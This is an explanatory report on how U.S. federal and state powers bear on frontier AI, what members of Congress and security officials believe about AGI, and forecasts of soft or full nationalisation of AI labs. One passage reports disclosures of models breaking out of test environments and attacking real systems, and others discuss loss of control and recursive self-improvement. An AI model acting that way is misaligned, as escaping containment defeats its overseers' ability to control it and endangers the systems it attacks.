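# How U.S. policymakers think about advanced AI, and whether government can steer it

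## The federal powers that bear on frontier AI

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the United States, largely with private money. No single federal law governs that work, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Federal officials instead use general powers, most of them older than the technology, to fund research, buy products, license exports, test models, investigate companies and issue orders to agencies. Congress can also write new law. Policymakers disagree about whether these powers can change how AI develops, and much of the disagreement is about what each power legally permits and who holds it.

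### Frontier models and what it takes to build one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho describe such models as the most advanced foundation models, which developers train on large datasets and which have many uses. National security agencies have reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Other American developers include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

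The "most capable" models are hard to define in law, so several bills use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of these models, covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that number, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take nearly four months.

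A frontier AI developer needs many specialised chips, data centres to house them and steady electricity to run and cool them. It also needs researchers and engineers who can keep a large training run from failing, and investors willing to fund a model before it earns anything. Government already affects all of these inputs. Export rules restrict where chips can go, permitting affects how soon a data centre opens, immigration law affects who can be hired, and tax law affects investment.

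### The levers and the bodies that hold them

Congress passes appropriations laws that set how much each agency may spend and for what purpose, and agencies then award contracts and grants. Harris and Cho report that in July 2025 four AI companies signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Department of Defense (which the administration also calls the Department of War). As a buyer, the government can negotiate terms or stop buying. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company had asked for contract exceptions covering fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Losing the government as a customer hurts a developer only as much as it wanted the business, but the Pentagon went further and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which made other contractors wary of its products.

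The Department of Energy, by contrast, can use public money to build some capacity of its own without bargaining for a company's cooperation. It oversees national laboratories with supercomputers and large stores of scientific data. *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025) describes a White House programme under which the Secretary of Energy is to join these resources into one system for AI-assisted research.

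The Commerce Department administers export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technology may go to which foreign countries or persons. They work mainly through licences. A company applies to ship a controlled item, and the department approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. Commerce can also put a foreign firm on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell controlled items to it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped, and in November it added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list. The controls are aimed at foreigners, but they can also constrain American developers with customers abroad. In June 2026, Commerce reportedly applied them to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days.

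The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), handles testing and standards. The office's new name is the title of its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" in that name means AI in general, as the White House has used the phrase since September 2026. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability.

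CAISI looks for capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Developers give it access to models before release, often with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). Evaluators can then measure what a model could do for someone who had defeated its protections. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and CIO Dive lists OpenAI and Anthropic as earlier partners. All of these agreements are voluntary, and although CAISI can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, it has no power to license models.

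The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can compel testimony and documents. It has opened an inquiry into several leading AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects it to use that power on executives. Section 5 of the FTC Act sets no safety standard for AI models, but it prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, which can give a voluntary promise some legal weight. In September 2026 several large companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Baker Botts found no formal enforcement mechanism in the accord, but a company that advertised such controls and did not run them might face a charge of deception.

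Congressional committees investigate too, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects them to do more of it in the coming year. Their tools are hearings, document requests and subpoenas, which WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use on agencies as well as companies. A committee cannot fine a developer or order it to change a model, but it can put facts on the public record, embarrass people and gather material for a bill.

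### Statutes and executive orders

Congress's strongest power over frontier AI is legislation. A statute can impose duties that companies haven't agreed to, name an agency to enforce them and set penalties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep reassessing the safety of their models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or even internal use after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk".

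The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and most bills never become law. After a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. If the committee approves the bill, it may reach the full chamber. A simple majority can pass it in the House. In the Senate, opponents can keep debate going unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, so most bills need 60 supporters in practice. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the President, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

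A current example is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting and direct the federal energy regulator to protect other electricity customers from data centres' costs. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, but it still faced amendments and a final Senate vote. Few proposals to regulate AI models can count on such a margin. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January 2027, four short of 60. A veto is also a real possibility, since the subheading of Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. Supporters of a measure sometimes try to attach it to a bill that Congress passes every year, which is why the current push for tighter chip controls centres on the annual defense bill.

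A President can sign an executive order without waiting for any of this, but its reach is narrower. The President heads the executive branch and can tell agencies how to use the powers they have. An order has legal effect only if it rests on the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a legal introduction for members of Congress. A House committee wrote in 1957 that such orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", a description that the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* calls widely accepted. The American Constitution Society (2025) explains that using an order to create an obligation or a penalty without either source of authority would be a legislative act and would encroach on Congress.

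The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Facing a steelworkers' strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes. Courts have since relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion than on the majority's. Jackson wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will.

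Congress can also delegate power in advance. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to put defense contracts first and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, within limits. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic. The Biden administration used it to require safety-test reports from AI companies, as Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The requirement had a statutory basis but still depended on who was President. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions the revocation approvingly in its opening.

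The order that renamed AI is a small example of what a president can and cannot do without Congress. On 29 September 2026 Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. He could do this alone because the instruction concerned the executive branch's own paperwork; the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* covers only "non-statutory documents". He could not change the definition of AI in federal statutes himself, so he asked his science adviser to propose legislative language within 60 days, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

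Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), follows the same pattern. Its commands and deadlines all apply to officials. They must develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a framework under which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Developers may decline, and one clause rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no formal obligation on developers in the order, but its lawyers wondered whether officials might use the review period to extract concessions.

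Their question applies beyond this one order. A President cannot create a new legal duty by signing an order, but he can have agencies use an old, broadly worded statute against a company that refuses a request. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has threatened to use export controls this way, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that the executive can already levy significant sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute or much justification. Courts can check such action afterwards, and one has permanently blocked a key designation against Anthropic, while an appeals court upheld another. But a lawsuit takes time, and a company that wants to release a product next month may prefer to comply, even if the programme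 is voluntary on paper.

### What the states may do

States can regulate AI without federal permission, and their laws stand unless Congress preempts them or a court finds that they conflict with the Constitution or federal law. According to WilmerHale, California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois have since replicated, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. State attorneys general can also bring cases under general consumer protection and privacy law. Because developers have little reason to train a separate model for each state, one large state's rule can shape a product that the whole country uses.

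Congress can stop this through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Stricter state laws survive if the federal law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have kept states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's Democratic co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November 2026 that turns this clause into a floor. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip an earlier proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, from a budget bill.

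With no such statute to rely on, Trump has turned to lawsuits and grants. His December 2025 order, summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband funds from states whose laws conflict with federal policy. The administration has also lobbied state lawmakers. In February 2026, White House staff wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that they were "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, died in the state Senate.

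### What counts as steering

Steering is a government choice that changes how AI development would otherwise have gone. It can change how soon new capabilities arrive (speed); which capabilities and uses developers pursue (direction); the tests, limits and security measures around a model (safeguards); and who decides what the model may do, who may use it and who can shut it down (control). A choice can change some of these without changing the others. A mandatory audit might improve safeguards without affecting speed, while a Pentagon takeover of a laboratory would shift control and might make development faster.

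An invented case shows why the comparison matters. A company called Northlake plans to release a model on 1 March. In January a federal agency asks for 30 days of testing first, and Northlake releases the model on 31 March. The agency's director tells Congress that she delayed the release by 30 days. But in February Northlake's engineers had found a fault that would have delayed it until 25 March anyway, so the agency's request added only six days. If the repair had taken until 31 March, the request would have added no delay, though the tests might still have improved the safeguards if they exposed a weakness that the company had missed.

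An observer can just as easily miss influence that government did have. Northlake might plan to drop one of its next model's protections, keep it for fear of the FTC, and release the model on schedule with every protection in place. An observer who saw only the release might conclude that government had no influence. Nobody can observe what would have happened if government had done nothing, so a claim of steering needs indirect evidence. The most useful kinds are company plans that predate the government's action and the conduct of similar developers that the action did not reach.

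## What members of Congress and officials say they believe

How hard officials push to use these powers depends partly on their beliefs about how capable AI will become, how dangerous it is, and what government should do about it. Many officials accept one of these beliefs and reject another. For example, someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, may not fear it or want to regulate it.

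Tom McClintock, a California Republican in the House, told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that AI could bring a "quantum leap in the quality of life", and that the less government had to do with it the better. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, expects a race to superintelligence, a term he uses as researchers do. At a June 2025 hearing, he said the United States should run that race with the urgency of the Manhattan Project (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

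### Who expects AGI

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, tried to cover every sitting member of Congress. Its author used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored the statements on how seriously they took AGI, how much they reflected a fear for humanity as a whole, and how much they focused on competition with China. Each final score is an average of the possible scores GPT-4o gave, weighted by the probability it assigned to each.

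The post names 21 members, about 4% of Congress, who take AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. The author plotted the AGI scores against a standard rating of members' ideology and found no partisan pattern.

The true number is probably higher. Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members, any of whom may still have a view. The list also omits Torres, although he had told a House committee that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of this century. The author calls the scores noisy and checked only some of them by hand.

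The expectation is far more common among people who work on national security. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Of these, 87% worked or had once worked for the U.S. government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, 47% had experience in the Defense Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 17% in Congress. Sixty-three per cent of respondents expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035, with superintelligence about five years later.

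These respondents are a poor guide to the average official, since 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. The published figures also combine current and former officials. They reflect the views of an informed group in and around government, some of whom write the threat assessments that others read.

### Who fears it

Republicans and Democrats who take AGI seriously tend to worry about different dangers. By the LessWrong author's descriptions, nine of the ten Democrats in this group show at least some concern about safety, while the tenth, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, worries mostly about losing to China. Only four of the ten Republicans show concern about safety, two of them with qualifications. The other six talk mainly or solely about the race with China.

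The wider data on fear are weaker. The author describes the plot of existential-risk scores as mostly noise, though most of the highest scorers are Democrats. Members at both ideological extremes also seemed more worried than moderates. A commenter pointed out that this could be an illusion, because Congress has so few moderates that few would appear among the high scorers even if they were equally worried.

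The post also argues that "those who know the technology fear it". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, programmed neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s. Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia is studying for a master's in machine learning. All three are among the members most concerned about safety. But three people is a small sample, and Beyer may have gone back to university because he was already worried.

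Some Republicans outside that list are also uneasy. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane of Arizona asked the experts whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" as it raced ahead. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story reposted by the office of California Rep. Dave Min, reports the question. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, was hopeful about AI's uses in medicine but had no faith that Congress would put guardrails in place in time. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, mostly marvelled at a factory that used AI and asked how districts could attract such firms.

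In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but opinions varied widely, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%. Tkeshelashvili describes the respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control, but a median of 33% doesn't support that description.

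Most respondents also did not equate a loss of control with disaster. Only one in four put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level they would accept, 61% gave an estimate at or above that level. This would include someone who would tolerate a 2% risk and estimated it at exactly 2%. When respondents ranked threats to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding agency to AI systems.

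The Future of Life Institute supported the survey. The institute has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Its support doesn't discredit the answers, but it may have affected who agreed to take part. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of models breaking out of test environments and attacking real systems, so those disclosures can't explain the fear that respondents reported.

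### What they want government to do

In June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS classified members of Congress as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed, based on their public statements and the bills they had sponsored. She usually classified members who backed more safeguards as critical, and those who wanted to remove regulation so that AI could advance as positive. She found enough material to classify 256 members, although her party breakdown of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents adds up to 255.

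Mathur classified nearly 70% of the Republicans as positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as critical. Fewer than 15% of the Republicans were critical, and fewer than 15% of the Democrats were positive. She calls her method subjective and notes that hardly any member supports or opposes AI unconditionally. None of the Republicans she spoke to opposed all regulation.

Mathur's result and the LessWrong post's finding of no partisan split can both be right, because Mathur measured what members want done about AI, while the post's plot without a split measured whether they take AGI seriously. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, takes AGI seriously and, according to the post, worries only about China getting there first. If he therefore wants data centres built faster, he belongs in Mathur's positive group. Sanders takes AGI just as seriously but sponsors a moratorium on data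 centres, which would make him a critic under her rule. A member who has never thought about AGI can also have firm opinions about chatbots, electricity bills and state law.

An older survey of local politicians also found that Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI but differed much more over policy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Majorities expected more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%) and threats to American democracy (53%). Democrats were more willing to support nearly every kind of regulation.

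Between the two waves, support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT for these changes. More than half of the officials said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

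Congress had a period of bipartisan agreement on AI in 2024, when a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats endorsed 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that much of this bipartisanship had since "ground to a halt", and he blamed President Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term for setting Congress back. If Magaziner is right, part of the Republican position in 2026 reflects loyalty to Trump and could change if Trump's position did.

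Congressional aides, who draft most of the text that members vote on, lean towards sharing AI regulation with the states. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports a poll by CNCT Capitol Pulse in which 57% of House and Senate staff preferred a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules to a single federal mandate. The wording favors that answer, since few people will reject an option described as reasonable. The answer also groups aides who want minimum federal standards that states can exceed with aides who would accept federal standards that states could rarely exceed.

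The security practitioners agreed more on specific prohibitions than on the odds of catastrophe. In Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 70% backed a ban on autonomous military action, 56% backed a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation, and 52% backed a ban on AI in mass surveillance. An official who thinks the chance of disaster is tiny can still support such a rule, which may explain the wider agreement.

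The consultancy Penta Group ran a much larger survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Sixty-nine per cent of Republicans used it daily, compared with 57% of Democrats, and 13% of Democrats avoided it at work altogether, compared with 5% of Republicans. These figures describe habits more than beliefs, since a staffer who drafts memos with a chatbot every morning may think its successors will be harmless or lethal. Still, Republicans, whose party wants lighter regulation, use AI more, and familiarity could be affecting their judgement of it.

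### Rivalry with China and loss of control

The House hearing of 25 June 2025 shows how officials combine a fear of China with a fear of the technology. The select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party titled the hearing "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and its chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened by declaring a new Cold War. Observers were struck by how much members of both parties then said about losing control of AI. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier, though it admitted that this might be wishful thinking and recalled a similar burst of interest in spring 2023.

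Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told members that the country was in two races. The first was with China for commercial, military and political advantage, and the second was "humanity against time", an effort to avoid losing control of superintelligence. Most of the members who spoke about control accepted that both races existed, but they linked them in different ways.

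Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. He also said that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe". Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. But he thought the United States had to be ahead to get one, since it would be hard "to regulate from behind".

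Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. He concluded that America had to win, and suggested that safety and speed conflicted. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered that seat belts and airbags had enlarged the market for cars and that safety would do the same for AI. Johnson replied that he wanted to believe it. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, sided with Johnson and said he worried more that the country would hamper itself.

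Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, raised recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and asked Beall what red line China must not be allowed to cross. Beall said it was the point at which an AGI-level system could build its own successors. He called this the place where "the danger starts" and said that American officials needed to be testing for it. Moran agreed completely, and finished by saying that the United States had to win the race. He took Beall's warning, which applied to any country that built such a system, as a reason to build one first.

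Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised a problem for this reasoning when she asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. If it could, an American victory would not remove the danger. Members who otherwise share the same fears disagree mainly about this. Someone who thinks the danger depends mainly on who builds the system will see delaying American developers as dangerous in itself, while anyone who thinks the system is dangerous whoever builds it will see haste as part of the problem.

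All sixteen members who attended sit on a committee focused on threats from China, and the witnesses had brought up much of the talk of superintelligence before the questions began. The transcript is good evidence of how these members reason, but not of how many others reason the same way.

The idea of a simple race met more resistance three months later, at a forum in the Capitol on 18 September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion among about 80 people, including Foster and Lieu. The forum followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not reveal who said it, so none of the views can be attributed to either congressman. The Future of Life Institute was also a partner in this event.

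Participants noted that Chinese policy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than on reaching AGI first, and several argued that competition between companies was setting the pace more than competition between governments. They were sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI, which Torres had invoked in June, because the original depended on secrecy and central government control, whereas private firms do most of today's work fairly openly. They also described two ways rivalry could lead to conflict. States might escalate over AI, for instance by trying to hold back a competitor's progress, or fast AI systems used in cyber operations or military decision-making might lead someone to misjudge an attack and escalate. They saw competition with China as helping to create the danger, whereas Johnson and Moran had treated winning that competition as the remedy.

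Officials in the executive branch have disagreed about how to weigh speed against caution. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, so the Pentagon concedes that the systems may be flawed but judges delay to be worse. The security practitioners, nearly half of whom had worked at the Pentagon, preferred a balance that favored caution.

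Dean Ball and a co-author put more weight on the danger in a *New York Times* essay of May 2026, which the blogger Currier (2026) excerpted. They wrote that although they came from different parties and had guided AI policy "under very different presidents", they agreed that AI already posed immediate risks to national security and that the country lacked a strong plan to deal with them. They too wrote that the United States was competing with authoritarian powers for control of AI's future. Among these officials, at least, believing in the race doesn't predict whether someone wants to speed up or take precautions.

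### Jobs

A third way members talk about AI is as a jobs issue, which requires no opinion on AGI. At the June hearing Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked who would benefit and who would be left behind, and compared AI with the automation and offshoring that had already hurt her district. She tied this to the race by calling the workforce America's greatest competitive advantage. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was most concerned about entry-level work. He raised the ideas of changing the tax code to favour hiring people over robots and creating a public employment programme for young people. When he asked Clark for recommendations, Clark proposed collecting more data from AI companies, and stuck to that when pressed.

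In the hearing and the NOTUS interviews, the people who raise concerns about job losses are mostly Democrats. Chellie Pingree of Maine told Mathur that being pro-business is no answer for a district where many people are losing their jobs. Many local officials had the same worry before recent models were released. In a survey by Hatz and colleagues, 48% of local officials expected AI to reduce jobs in their communities, while 17% expected an increase. Seventy-six per cent thought retraining would be beneficial, but 58% rejected a universal basic income.

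These concerns lead to different policies than a fear of losing control of AI does. Retraining or a tax on automation would help people cope with AI without changing how any company trains or tests a model. A member of Congress can be very worried about AI, and be scored as a critic in a database, without wanting to steer its development.

### What public statements cannot show

Mathur emailed every member to ask whether she had classified them correctly. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Anxious aides to the Democrats she had marked as critical called, emailed and texted to say that the label was too simple and that their boss also cared about innovation. She then moved about a dozen members out of the critical group. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member recorded as more positive.

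One of those she moved was Dave Min, the California Democrat whose office had reposted the story about the April roundtable. At the roundtable, he had said that without proactive thinking about AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". In his statement to NOTUS, he praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and asked for thoughtful attention to safety and the workforce. Both statements could be sincere, but his place in the database depended on which one Mathur used, and he knew the NOTUS statement would help decide it.

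Members have reasons to sound more or less favourable to AI than they are. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the AI industry was spending heavily on the 2026 elections and that this obviously affected members. Others feel pressure from voters who dislike data centres, or from a president who dislikes regulation. A confidential survey like the one of security practitioners removes some of that pressure, but it includes only people willing to answer more than 70 questions about AI.

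Both databases also describe the Congress that is about to leave. The members who first take their seats in January 2027 appear in neither.

Votes are a better guide than speeches to what members of Congress believe. A commenter on *What Washington Says About AGI* who had recently started working in policy warned that some of the politicians who understand an issue best are also the most beholden to special interests. The commenter wrote that a member can say he is concerned about a danger and then vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has some flaw he can use as an excuse.

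## The view that the state will take control

Some forecasters think what members of Congress believe about AI today matters little, because events will change their minds. They expect AI to become capable enough to determine which country would win a war. They argue that officials will recognize this, probably late and after a shock, and then take control of frontier AI, because no government leaves such a technology in private hands.

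A person can accept this forecast without wanting it to come true. The middle step is only partly complete. Most of the security practitioners surveyed in 2026 expect AGI soon, but few members of Congress are on record as taking it seriously.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an early member of an OpenAI team that worked on controlling superintelligence, published the first well-known statement of this view in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. In one essay, *IV. The Project*, he called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence. He expected a government effort, which he named The Project, in which the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

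Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why officials would want the state to take control. He thinks no private company could keep out Chinese spies who had made stealing its models their top priority, and that this alone might be reason enough. He also thinks a chief executive should not command superintelligence, just as one should not command nuclear weapons, and that competition would tempt at least one laboratory to neglect safety. He writes that regulation might be enough if AI advanced slowly, but that the decisive year would be more like fighting a war than setting standards.

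He expects officials to respond slowly and then suddenly, as they did with Covid. In early March 2020 few of them took the disease seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated money equal to more than a tenth of GDP. The government took longer to act on the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full effort began only in December 1941. A long period of official neglect is therefore little evidence against his forecast until the dates he gave have passed.

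So far Aschenbrenner has done better on the technology than on the government. He expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, reported that OpenAI's o3 model already outperformed such experts on advanced science questions. He also expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps a model that could hack critical systems by itself. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

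He wrote that in 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington would turn sombre and officials would ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Some members of Congress do ask such questions, but the President still opposes regulation, and participation under his June 2026 order on frontier models is voluntary. He expected the Project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. Those deadlines have not passed, but as of December 2026 the leading laboratories remain separate private companies, and Congress has appropriated nothing close to trillions of dollars for a merged laboratory.

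Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists another of Aschenbrenner's predictions, that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. The 24 months ended in June 2026. A successful theft could stay secret for years, so outsiders can't tell whether he was right.

The forecast is also vague about what would count as The Project. Aschenbrenner says that it need not be literal nationalization and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. If so, the defense contracts that AI companies already hold are a modest start. But most of the essay describes a single merged effort under a government chain of command, and nothing like that exists. The blogger Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads the essay as a call for "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history", even though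 Aschenbrenner professes great faith in the private sector. Aschenbrenner says he held the usual view of government until he joined an AI laboratory and saw how poorly equipped the laboratory was.

### Control without ownership

In *Soft Nationalization* (August 2024), Cheng and Katzke agreed that national security would draw the government in, but they thought a single state project unlikely. They expected soft nationalization, in which the government controls AI companies' main decisions without owning the companies. Officials would gain this control gradually, by adding or tightening rules as new worries arose, and would take over a company only as a last resort.

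Cheng and Katzke doubt that the Manhattan Project is a useful model because frontier AI is already a private industry with more than $1 trillion in funding and tens of thousands of participants. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of their business. Nvidia, whose chips the laboratories depend on, was worth $3 trillion. Taking over any of these companies would wipe out shareholders' value and provoke a legal and political fight. They also think that American policymakers credit private competition for the country's lead in AI and would be afraid to end it. If narrower controls provided enough security, government ownership would add a great deal of trouble for little gain.

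They list thirteen sets of levers, most of which run from ordinary regulation to something close to state control.

| Lever | A mild use | A strong use |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key metrics and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside laboratories |
| Management | Government advisers to company leaders | Government appointment of executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of key teams into a federal agency |
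| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A federal agency as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports on use and misuse | Federal control of all uses |
| Computing power | A register of chips | Federal ownership of major computing clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory government employment |
| Research | Classification of some results | Federal ownership of intellectual property |
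| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Compulsory audits by federal agencies |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off switch |
| Shareholding | A stake of 10% to 25% | A full buyout |
| Profits and tax | Limits on shifting profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns |

Even in the most drastic of the three imagined scenarios, set in 2035, the government nationalizes only one AI company, a biotech startup that has discovered a way to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys out the shareholders, takes over the staff and bans private research on the method.

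The Cairo Review concluded in mid-2026 that soft nationalization was already under way in the United States, though formal nationalization was not close. In its account, the government first learns what laboratories are doing through tests and reports, then gains a say over some releases, and later ties the companies into classified work and gives them priority for chips and power. A takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures disappoint officials or a crisis hits. The process could speed up if a model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, officials hear about a major training run too late, the military comes to depend on frontier models, or there is a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

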